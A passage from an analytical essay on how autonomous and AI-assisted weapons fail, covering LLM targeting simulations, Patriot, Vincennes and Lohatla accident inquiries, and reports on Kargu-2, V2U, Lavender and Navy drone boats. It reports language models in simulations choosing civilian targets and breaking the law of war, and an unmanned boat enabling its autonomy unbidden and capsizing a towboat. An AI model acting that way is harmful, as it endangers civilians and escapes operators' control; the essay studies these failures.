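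Of the nine models, the best commercial ones mostly kept to the law, while small models designed to run on limited hardware broke it at rates approaching 70%. Drones may have to carry such small models where jamming cuts them off from a data centre. Performance also fell sharply when Li and colleagues compressed models to save memory or removed information from the scenarios. Asking models to reason explicitly reduced violations. The researchers chose situations full of legal dilemmas, such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings, so the 70% figure does not predict how often models would break the law on ordinary missions.

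*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as states and chose what to attack over many turns. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A score for the expected harm to civilians rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns, from 16.5 to 27.7, which a test that asked each model a single question would have missed.

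These results concern unintended targets, although the Pentagon may count a strike as intended once an officer has approved it. The models had a bug in the narrow sense only if someone had specified that they must never propose such targets. Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how a system adapted for military use would behave, and newer models may do better. The results are stronger evidence that an army changes the risk it poses to civilians when it switches models, even if it changes nothing else.

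In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, staff and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. An unworkable plan is a bug in the broad sense, and also in the narrow sense if the specification required every plan to be workable. The results probably apply to real operations better than those of the simulated crises do, because military staff perform this task in their work. The exercise also shows how speed can weaken an operator's control. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three of their own.

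## Accident investigations

A bad plan in an exercise like DASH-2 only wastes an air force's time, but official investigators have also studied fatal accidents in which automated air defences fired live missiles and shells. These weapons followed fixed rules and had no trained classifiers, and in most cases a person had to approve the shot. The accidents still show how crews and automated weapons fail together, and in the deadliest of them the equipment worked almost exactly as designed.

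### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery stationed there to stop such attacks did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the battery's computer.

When a Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to predict where it will be at the radar's next look. It then searches only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If it finds the object there, it treats it as a confirmed Scud.

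The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by one-tenth to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. GAO's figures imply that it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the error grows to

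3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

At about 2,000 metres a second, the speed that GAO's table seems to assume, a missile travels 687 metres in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the Army office that maintained the software, a Patriot couldn't track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

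On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had collected no such data because they feared that recorders might shut down their batteries. Army officials assumed that other users didn't run the system for so long, but they wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. Five days later they told users that very long run times could cause a shift, without specifying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, the crew could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

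Calling the drift a bug in the narrow sense assumes that the Patriot was required to track targets accurately during long runs. Its designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so the original specification may not have covered a run of 100 hours. But the Army had since adapted the software to stop Scuds from fixed positions, and any sensible requirement for that job would rule out losing the target after a day. Programmers corrected the error in the code.

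The battery didn't fire, so it engaged no unintended target. Its operators hadn't lost control of it either, since they could have restarted it at any time. It was unsafe only under the definition based on malfunction.

### Two friendly aircraft

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

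The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered a coded radio challenge. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, were very broad because they were meant to cover the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

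In the radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery's encrypted challenge was working, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew less about the aircraft around them. By "autonomously", the board means that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that it chose its own targets.

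The crew had the last chance to prevent the mistake. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

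The second shootdown came on 2 April, when a Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, instantly killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), which draws partly on correspondence with the Army researcher John Hawley, the Army had kept its Patriots on standby after the loss of the Tornado to prevent automatic launches. One battery's computer then reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the switch caused it to fire, which the operator either didn't know would happen or had forgotten. Investigators never established why the missile hit the F/A-18. Its seeker may have locked on to the nearest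 aircraft.

Scharre writes elsewhere in the paper that humans were "in the loop" for both engagements, which doesn't fit this account well. The operator of the second battery approved a change of status but did not approve a shot. Of these accidents, this one is the closest to an autonomous weapon selecting its own target, although the target was a false signal.

The Patriots fired 11 times in that war, so these two mistakes were 18% of their engagements. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or about 20,000 for each mistake. The two rates differ so much because real targets were rare, as with the drone on the ordinary road.

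The Patriot that hit the Tornado had no obvious bug in the narrow sense, because it applied the criteria in its program. The Tornado's own IFF did have a fault. The cause of the false track on 2 April is too uncertain to classify.

### What the Vincennes displayed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and his superiors' comments. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, recorded data second by second, so the investigators could compare the data with what the crew remembered.

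The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats. Standing orders told crews to label aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew suspected the flight from the start. An operator then sent an IFF challenge and read a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator had aimed the challenge at the airfield, and the equipment didn't track the aircraft as it moved, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but most of the team now believed they were tracking an F-14.

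Around the moment of firing, the identification supervisor remembered seeing something very different from what Aegis had recorded:

| | Aegis data | Supervisor's account |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,000 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 380 knots | 445 knots |

Altitude mattered because an aircraft descending towards a ship looks more like an attacker. The correct altitude was available on individual consoles, but the large screens the captain used couldn't show it in real time. An operator kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, and the officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the nearest console. Medical experts whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress misread information so that it fits what they already expect.

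Not everyone made the mistake. One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the suggestion. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. But unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

The crew of the Vincennes repeatedly warned the aircraft and got no reply. When the aircraft was about ten miles away, the captain turned the firing key. Aegis did only what people ordered, and it did not launch until the officer coordinating air defence, who had been pressing the wrong button, pressed the right one.

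Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its data were accurate. He pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. He also recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His conclusion and his recommendation are both reasonable, and together they describe a system that was reliable but not safe, in Leveson's terms, because it had no bug in the narrow sense but still made a fatal mistake easier.

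Flight 655 is also a real example of the kind of mistake made by the hypothetical commander who takes a school for a barracks. The Pentagon's current definition of an unintended engagement does not settle whether either case counts as one, though hardly anyone would say that the captain hit the intended target.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft gun fired on South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, killing nine and injuring 15. The next day's newspapers suggested that a robot had gone out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun swinging wildly and firing hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. ITWeb reported that the military was investigating a possible software glitch, but also quoted an army spokesman who assumed that the problem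 was mechanical.

Later official accounts describe a much shorter burst. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, on the soldiers' first day of training with live ammunition. Technicians had just finished repairing one of them. When it fired, its mount swung 90 degrees to the left, and it fired eight shells in two seconds, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008). The newspaper puts the burst at one-eighth of a second, but nobody could have stopped the gun in time on either figure.

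The military inquiry and the police both ruled out software and human negligence. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the inquiry found a break in a part connecting the hand-operated drive to the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The inquiry recommended that the army have the guns redesigned and retest them before accepting them.

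Richard Young, an outside expert who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to have been missing its end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. If so, the broken part made the gun turn, and the lack of end-stops let it turn far enough to hit the people beside it.

Using this accident as evidence about autonomous weapons calls for caution. The gun had computerised equipment, but neither finding suggests that it selected the soldiers as targets, and a gearbox failure could also have turned a gun that had no computer.

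### How the accidents compare

| Accident | Deaths | Bug in the narrow sense | Unintended target | Control lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | 28 | Almost certainly | No, it never fired | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | None found in the Patriot | Yes | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Flight 655, 1988 | About 290 | No | Yes | No |
| Lohatla, 2007 | 9 | Yes, a broken part | Yes | Yes |

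The failures listed in the table's columns don't always occur together. The Patriot at Dhahran had a bug but didn't hit an unintended target. The Vincennes hit an airliner even though its weapon system was working. Lohatla has a clear "yes" in every column, although its gun was the least autonomous of these weapons when it failed. The F/A-18 case is marked "partly" because the operator could have prevented the launch by leaving the battery on standby, but didn't know what switching it out of standby would do.

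Inspectors who looked only for narrow bugs would have passed the systems that shot down the Tornado and Flight 655. The two shootdowns caused about 292 of the 330 deaths, but nearly all of those were on Flight 655, so the death count is weak evidence of which cause is most common. Both shootdowns, like the crash of the Mars Polar Lander, are counterexamples to the narrow version of the reduction claim.

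Every accident in the table involved a bug in the broad sense, and the Pentagon's list of causes of failure would cover most of them. But much of what the investigators recommended had nothing to do with equipment. The Ministry of Defence published five of the British board's 12 recommendations, and only one of those five was about hardware. The other four dealt with planning airspace and passing on the lessons.

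### How much damage before someone intervenes

The shooting in each of these accidents ended quickly, but Scharre argues that a fully autonomous weapon could keep firing for much longer. His argument depends on what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. It doesn't assume that such weapons make more mistakes than people do. Damage potential rises with the power of each shot, the rate of fire, the supply of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach and the time someone takes to intervene.

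Suppose an air-defence battery carries 16 missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy every 30 seconds. If an operator has to approve each launch and realises the mistake after the first, the battery shoots at one aircraft. If the battery fires without approval and a supervisor needs just under two minutes to notice and stop it, it shoots at four. With no supervisor, it shoots at 16. The software and its error rate are the same in each case.

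Scharre compares two real anti-radar weapons, the American HARM missile and the Harpy. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so a targeting fault gives it more chances to hit the wrong target, though each Harpy can attack only once. A reusable drone with the same fault and several missiles could do more damage. If an army owns a thousand such drones, they will all have the fault, whereas a thousand human soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

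This seems right, though incomplete, and it explains why loss of control deserves its own column even though it rarely appears in the table. Operator control often fails to prevent a system's first mistake but can keep the mistake from being repeated. After the Tornado was lost, the Army could change how it operated every Patriot in the theatre. But the next day an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, and within two weeks of the first shootdown a Patriot shot down a second aircraft.

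The argument is weaker if the operator believes whatever the machine reports. An Army investigation that Scharre quotes criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". A crew like that would approve the second launch, and perhaps the third. Scharre accepts this and says such a person is in the loop in name only. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), goes a little further and argues that human-machine teams alone would not be enough to prevent unintended harm.

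Flight 655 is a harder case for Scharre's view, because the people were wrong even though the computer's data were right. A program that used the radar's altitude data would not have classified the plane as diving. But it might have fired anyway, because the flight had come from an airfield that fighters used, was approaching the ship and didn't answer warnings. Human judgment worked better in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm.

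Scharre wants machines and people to check each other. His model is an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and marks the airspace around them as off limits to fire, and an operator then confirms each target. Aegis had accurate data in 1988 but no comparable way to use it to stop a launch. Such checks, however, need more time than a saturation attack may allow.

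### Accidents without a single fault

Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argues in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. In Perrow's theory, a system is at risk if it is both complex, meaning its parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Small failures that would be harmless alone can then combine into a disaster.

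Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but did not close. Its indicator light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and more than two hours to discover the open one.

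The loss of the Tornado fits this pattern. The computer had to misclassify the aircraft, the IFF had to fail and the crew had to approve the launch, and any one of them could have prevented it. Suppose that each of these safeguards fails once in 100 times. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 encounters.

If the crew always believes the computer, though, the crew is no longer a separate safeguard, and the shootdown rate rises to one in 10,000. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft during the invasion. At these invented rates, a million encounters would lead to one shootdown with a sceptical crew and 100 with a trusting one.

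Perrow's theory is a problem for the reduction claim even if each small failure counts as a bug. Engineers can fix the leaking seal or the unlit warning light, but they can't list every combination of small failures in advance, and the next accident will probably involve a different one. Perrow recommends radically redesigning the most dangerous systems or shutting them down.

Normal accident theory doesn't explain every accident here. At Dhahran, a single error in the code disabled the Patriot battery, and the Army had known about the error for two weeks. Calling accidents "inevitable" can also mislead, because the risk in any given period may still be small. If a weapon has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a yearly chance of 0.01%, it is only about 1%. Either weapon would almost certainly have an accident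 eventually, but an army could reasonably accept the second risk and refuse the first. Critics could also object that almost any accident with several causes can be called "normal" afterwards.

### The reply from safe organisations

Some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. Their members are highly trained, expect things to go wrong and study near misses as closely as accidents.

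The US Navy's submarine service is the best military example. From 1915 to 1963 it lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or one every three years. After USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that controls how submarines are designed, built and tested. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 more by 2003. Scharre quotes a rear admiral who told Congress that year that the Navy had lost one, USS Scorpion, which had not been certified under the programme.

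Other things about submarines also changed over those decades, but the difference is too large to dismiss, and it is good evidence that accidents in complex weapons are not inevitable. Scharre replies that the submarine service is unusual within the American armed forces, and that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every army that buys autonomous weapons to the same standard. He also points to nuclear weapons, which militaries have the strongest incentive to handle carefully. In 2007 an American bomber carried six of them across the country without its crew knowing.

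Another difference is that SUBSAFE is meant to keep a submarine from sinking, which everybody aboard wants. An autonomous weapon has to tell targets from other things while an enemy tries to confuse it, and a navy can't certify the enemy's behaviour.

The Patriot's history partly supports both sides. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and the Defense Science Board found that the IFF's poor performance was well known from exercises and was puzzled that nobody had seriously tried to fix it. A high-reliability organisation would have treated those exercises as near misses, so the 2003 accidents were at least partly preventable. But the US Army, among the richest and most experienced in the world, still didn't prevent them, and armies with less money and practice will probably do worse.

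### What the inquiries can't settle

These few accidents span two decades, and they are well known because they were disasters. They can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. They provide no evidence about whether a weapon would resist its operators, since none of these weapons could plan. They also don't show how often an operator stopped a bad shot, and without that number nobody can work out how much human control helps.

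Secrecy further limits the evidence. South Africa's inquiry had finished by January 2008, when Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reported that an opposition party was demanding the release of the inquiry's report. The party was still asking under a later minister. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, the government answered that the matter was so sensitive that the chief of the defence force would tell the minister the findings in person, if she requested them. The public therefore knows the official cause mainly from what an earlier minister told reporters, and outsiders can't check whether the end-stops were in place. The published report on Flight 655 has names and some passages blacked out, and the investigators never obtained the airliner's flight recorder.

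Investigators also work for institutions that have an interest in the findings. British and American officials examined the same Tornado wreck and shared their evidence. The British board criticised the Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and crew training, as well as the aircraft's IFF. Britain's junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command emphasised the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the rules in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The findings are compatible, but an army that reads only the American ones might see no reason to change its rules.

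The Vincennes inquiry was closer to an institution investigating itself. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which oversaw American forces in the Gulf, including the task force whose standing orders labelled aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies. His report did correct the Pentagon's first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had said the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor, whereas Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

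Fogarty's superiors still disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal" to the captain's decision. He also ordered a correction to the rule about aircraft from Iran. Crowe thought the report probably made no difference and mainly blamed Iran for starting the sea battle and letting an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy disciplined no one. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described an earlier leak of the findings as clearing Aegis at the crew's expense. An inquiry that blames either the crew or the machine can easily overlook the screen between them, which displayed accurate data but left out the altitude.

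## Reports from recent wars and weapon tests

The officers who investigated the Vincennes had second-by-second recordings from the ship. The public has no comparable records for the AI systems that armies have used since 2020. Its information comes from a UN panel, manufacturers, intelligence agencies of countries at war, anonymous officers and reporters with leaked documents. These sources can often establish that an army used a system, but they seldom show why the system hit a particular person or object.

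### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. A year later a UN panel of experts described the retreat in a report, and several news outlets concluded from it that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM.

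Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross's website, reproduces the panel's passage. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

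This describes how the weapons were set up, but not whether any of them attacked without a link to an operator. The word "or" also leaves open which weapon hit which convoy. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reproduces, says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones, but the panel used that phrase for the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

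Experts interviewed by The Verge disagreed about the rest. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

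STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said an operator has to press a button, according to the EurAsian Times. This contradicts the panel if the operator must press the button for each target, but not if one press launches a drone that then finds its own targets. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes another denial by the Turkish defence official İsmail Demir, who said the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. But the panel was describing an offensive by Libyan forces, who may not have followed Turkish procedure. In 2025 STM called a new version of the Kargu "fully autonomous", but that version homes in on radio signals to attack other drones, so the description doesn't settle whether the earlier drone attacks autonomously.

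An article on the Hungarian site Corvinák claims that in March 2020 a Kargu-2 malfunctioned, identified targets in a populated area and caused civilian casualties. The panel's account of the attacks mentions neither a malfunction nor civilian deaths. The article gives no source, and it says the drone belonged to Haftar's army but was meant to attack Haftar's soldiers. Without better evidence, the Kargu-2 is not a sound example of an autonomous weapon that malfunctioned and killed civilians.

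The Kargu-2's intended targets were Haftar's troops. If the panel was right, the weapon was unsafe only under the definition based on operator control, and only if its users couldn't call it back. In that case, the users would have given up control deliberately rather than because of a malfunction, as an army does when it leaves the radio receiver out of a drone to prevent jamming.

A flight log could show whether the drone had a working link when it attacked, which mode its operator had chosen, and whether anyone had sent an abort command. To test the story about civilians, an investigator would also need the list of target types loaded before launch. Watching the attack wouldn't help much because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 working autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

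### The V2U in Ukraine

The evidence about Russia's V2U is better, because Ukrainian specialists have taken apart recovered drones. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence agency as saying the drone's key feature is its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The agency found a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact module that can run AI software on board. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds that the drone may navigate by comparing its camera footage with images stored on a 128-gigabyte drive.

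These parts show that the V2U could recognise targets by itself, but not that it did so on any particular flight. Ukraine also has a reason to make the claim, since it wants foreign governments to stop such components from reaching Russia.

The strongest evidence that Russia has used a fully autonomous weapon in combat comes from intercepted V2U drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that those intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication. Nobody can choose a target for such a drone in flight, so it must either select one itself or attack one that its users chose before launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in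 combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, is more sceptical about AI drones in general. It argues that they still need an operator's guidance, for example to identify a target, and usually need some communication with the operator. The later V2Us seem not to need that communication.

CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then struck in a coordinated way. It treats this as evidence that the drones chose their own targets and made decisions as a group. But V2Us still carried modems in May, before the interceptions of June and July, so an operator may have redirected them. People on the ground could have seen the drones circle, but they couldn't have known whether the drones had left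 a planned route.

The drones have distinctive markings on their wings, and CSIS suggests that they may coordinate by recognising each other by sight, but says that this can't be confirmed.

The later V2Us fit the definition based on operator control, because nobody can stop one after launch. The attack in May fits the definition based on unintended targets only if the Russian users didn't mean to hit those people and vehicles. Several explanations are possible:

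- The users told the drones to attack any group of vehicles, and the drones followed that rule. This would be a bug only in the broad sense, and only if the users hadn't meant the rule to cover civilians.
- The users limited the drones to military vehicles, and the software mistook civilian ones for them. Whether this was a bug in the narrow sense would depend on the error rate that the specification allowed.
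- The specification required the drones to stay on their route, and they left it without an order. This would be a bug in the narrow sense.
- An operator saw the group and ordered the attack. The drones would then have had no bug at all, and the operator may have committed a war crime.

The flight log, the mission file and any messages sent through the modem could rule out most of these explanations. Some of that data may have survived, since Ukrainian experts have analysed software from recovered drones. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that detects objects in images and sorts them into classes. The classes that Russian engineers trained it on, and those they allowed it to attack, would show a good deal about what they intended. But the specification is presumably in Russia, and without it nobody can establish that there was a bug in the narrow sense of software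 departing from its specification.

### Lavender and harm accepted in advance

Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and officers then decided whether to bomb them. The system fired no weapons itself, so it can't show how an autonomous weapon fails. But it is relevant to whether harm counts as a failure if the users accepted it beforehand. That question was also unresolved in the case of the commander who launched drones knowing that half their strikes would hit the wrong vehicles.

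*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew the system made what officers regarded as "errors" in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. According to Ynet, the army approved wide use of the system after finding 90% accuracy in a random sample. Common Dreams, citing the same investigation, reports that the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in strikes on senior Hamas officials.

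The 10% is a share of the people Lavender marked, so it is comparable to the share of a drone's strikes that are unintended, not to the drone's 1% false-alarm rate, which applied to all passing civilian vehicles. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. It is less clear what counted as an error. Common Dreams quotes Abraham as writing that the people wrongly marked "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all", but the original article also mentions people with a loose connection to militant groups.

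The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. According to the statement, analysts must independently verify each target, and commanders must assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike. The IDF also rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, points out that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

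If the officers' account is accurate, though, a man whom Lavender wrongly marked and the army then killed died because of a mistake. That mistake is still a failure even if it falls within the 10% error rate the army accepted in exchange for speed, because the army presumably would have preferred every name to be right.

The civilian deaths that the army expected when it attacked a Hamas commander are different, because nothing failed if the officer who approved the strike knew that civilians would probably die. Nothing failed in the hypothetical case either, when the commander blew up an ammunition depot and killed the watchman next door. People can still condemn the officer's decision, but calling these deaths a bug would mistake a choice for a technical problem.

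A rough test is whether the officer would have cancelled the strike if they had known the truth. The officer would probably have spared the wrongly marked man, but already knew about the civilians. The test is less clear when officers choose not to find out. One officer defended the reliance on Lavender, saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". The wrong identifications were still mistakes, but officers had deliberately not checked them.

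A mistake is therefore still a failure even if it falls within an accepted tolerance, although some of the worst harm may involve no mistake. The Pentagon partly blurs the difference between mistakes and harm by counting only "unacceptable" collateral damage as unintended. If officials decided to accept 100 civilian deaths instead of ten, they would have fewer unintended engagements to report, even though more people would die.

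To learn how often Lavender was wrong, investigators would need the random sample, the army's definition of an error and the evidence that analysts checked for each name. The IDF is right that a commander is legally judged on the information available before a strike. But people can usually recognise a wrong identification only afterwards, so an army has to use hindsight to count its failures.

### Maven and the 2026 war in Iran

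The Pentagon also has AI software that helps officers choose targets. Lawfare writes that Project Maven's software, which Palantir was instrumental in building, reportedly supported American forces in the war against Iran in the first half of 2026. The article doesn't link the software to a strike on an unintended target or show that a software error caused one.

If such a strike had occurred, it would fit the definition based on unintended targets, but investigators could learn little about the cause from the bomb damage. A building can end up on a target list because software misread a new image, an analyst relied on an old one, or an officer typed the wrong coordinates. Investigators would need the target's file as it stood when an officer approved the strike, including who or what had proposed the target, how old the images were and whether anyone had raised a doubt. They would also have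 to compare the software's recommendation with the officer's final order.

### The Navy's unmanned boats

The US Navy's trials of unmanned boats are better documented, because reporters obtained videos and internal documents. Most of the trials involved the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a small boat built by BlackSea Technologies. Other companies, including L3Harris and Anduril, supplied software to steer it. The Pentagon was in a hurry, as its Replicator programme had until August 2025 to deliver thousands of sea and air drones.

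*When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a Law in Action blog post very hostile to Anduril, reports that in May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on the company's software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews did not finish towing them to shore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is a sensible response to a command that a boat can't interpret, but a group of stationary boats can endanger other vessels.

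The most dangerous of these incidents happened on 23 June in a harbour in southern California. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account of it from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. A towboat was pulling a GARC out to sea with the GARC's engine in neutral and its autonomy mode off. Then the autonomy mode, which required the GARC to stay 80 metres from all other objects, came on. The GARC sped away while still tied to the towboat, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control and was thrown into the water. Other crews rescued him within about three minutes, and he wasn't seriously hurt.

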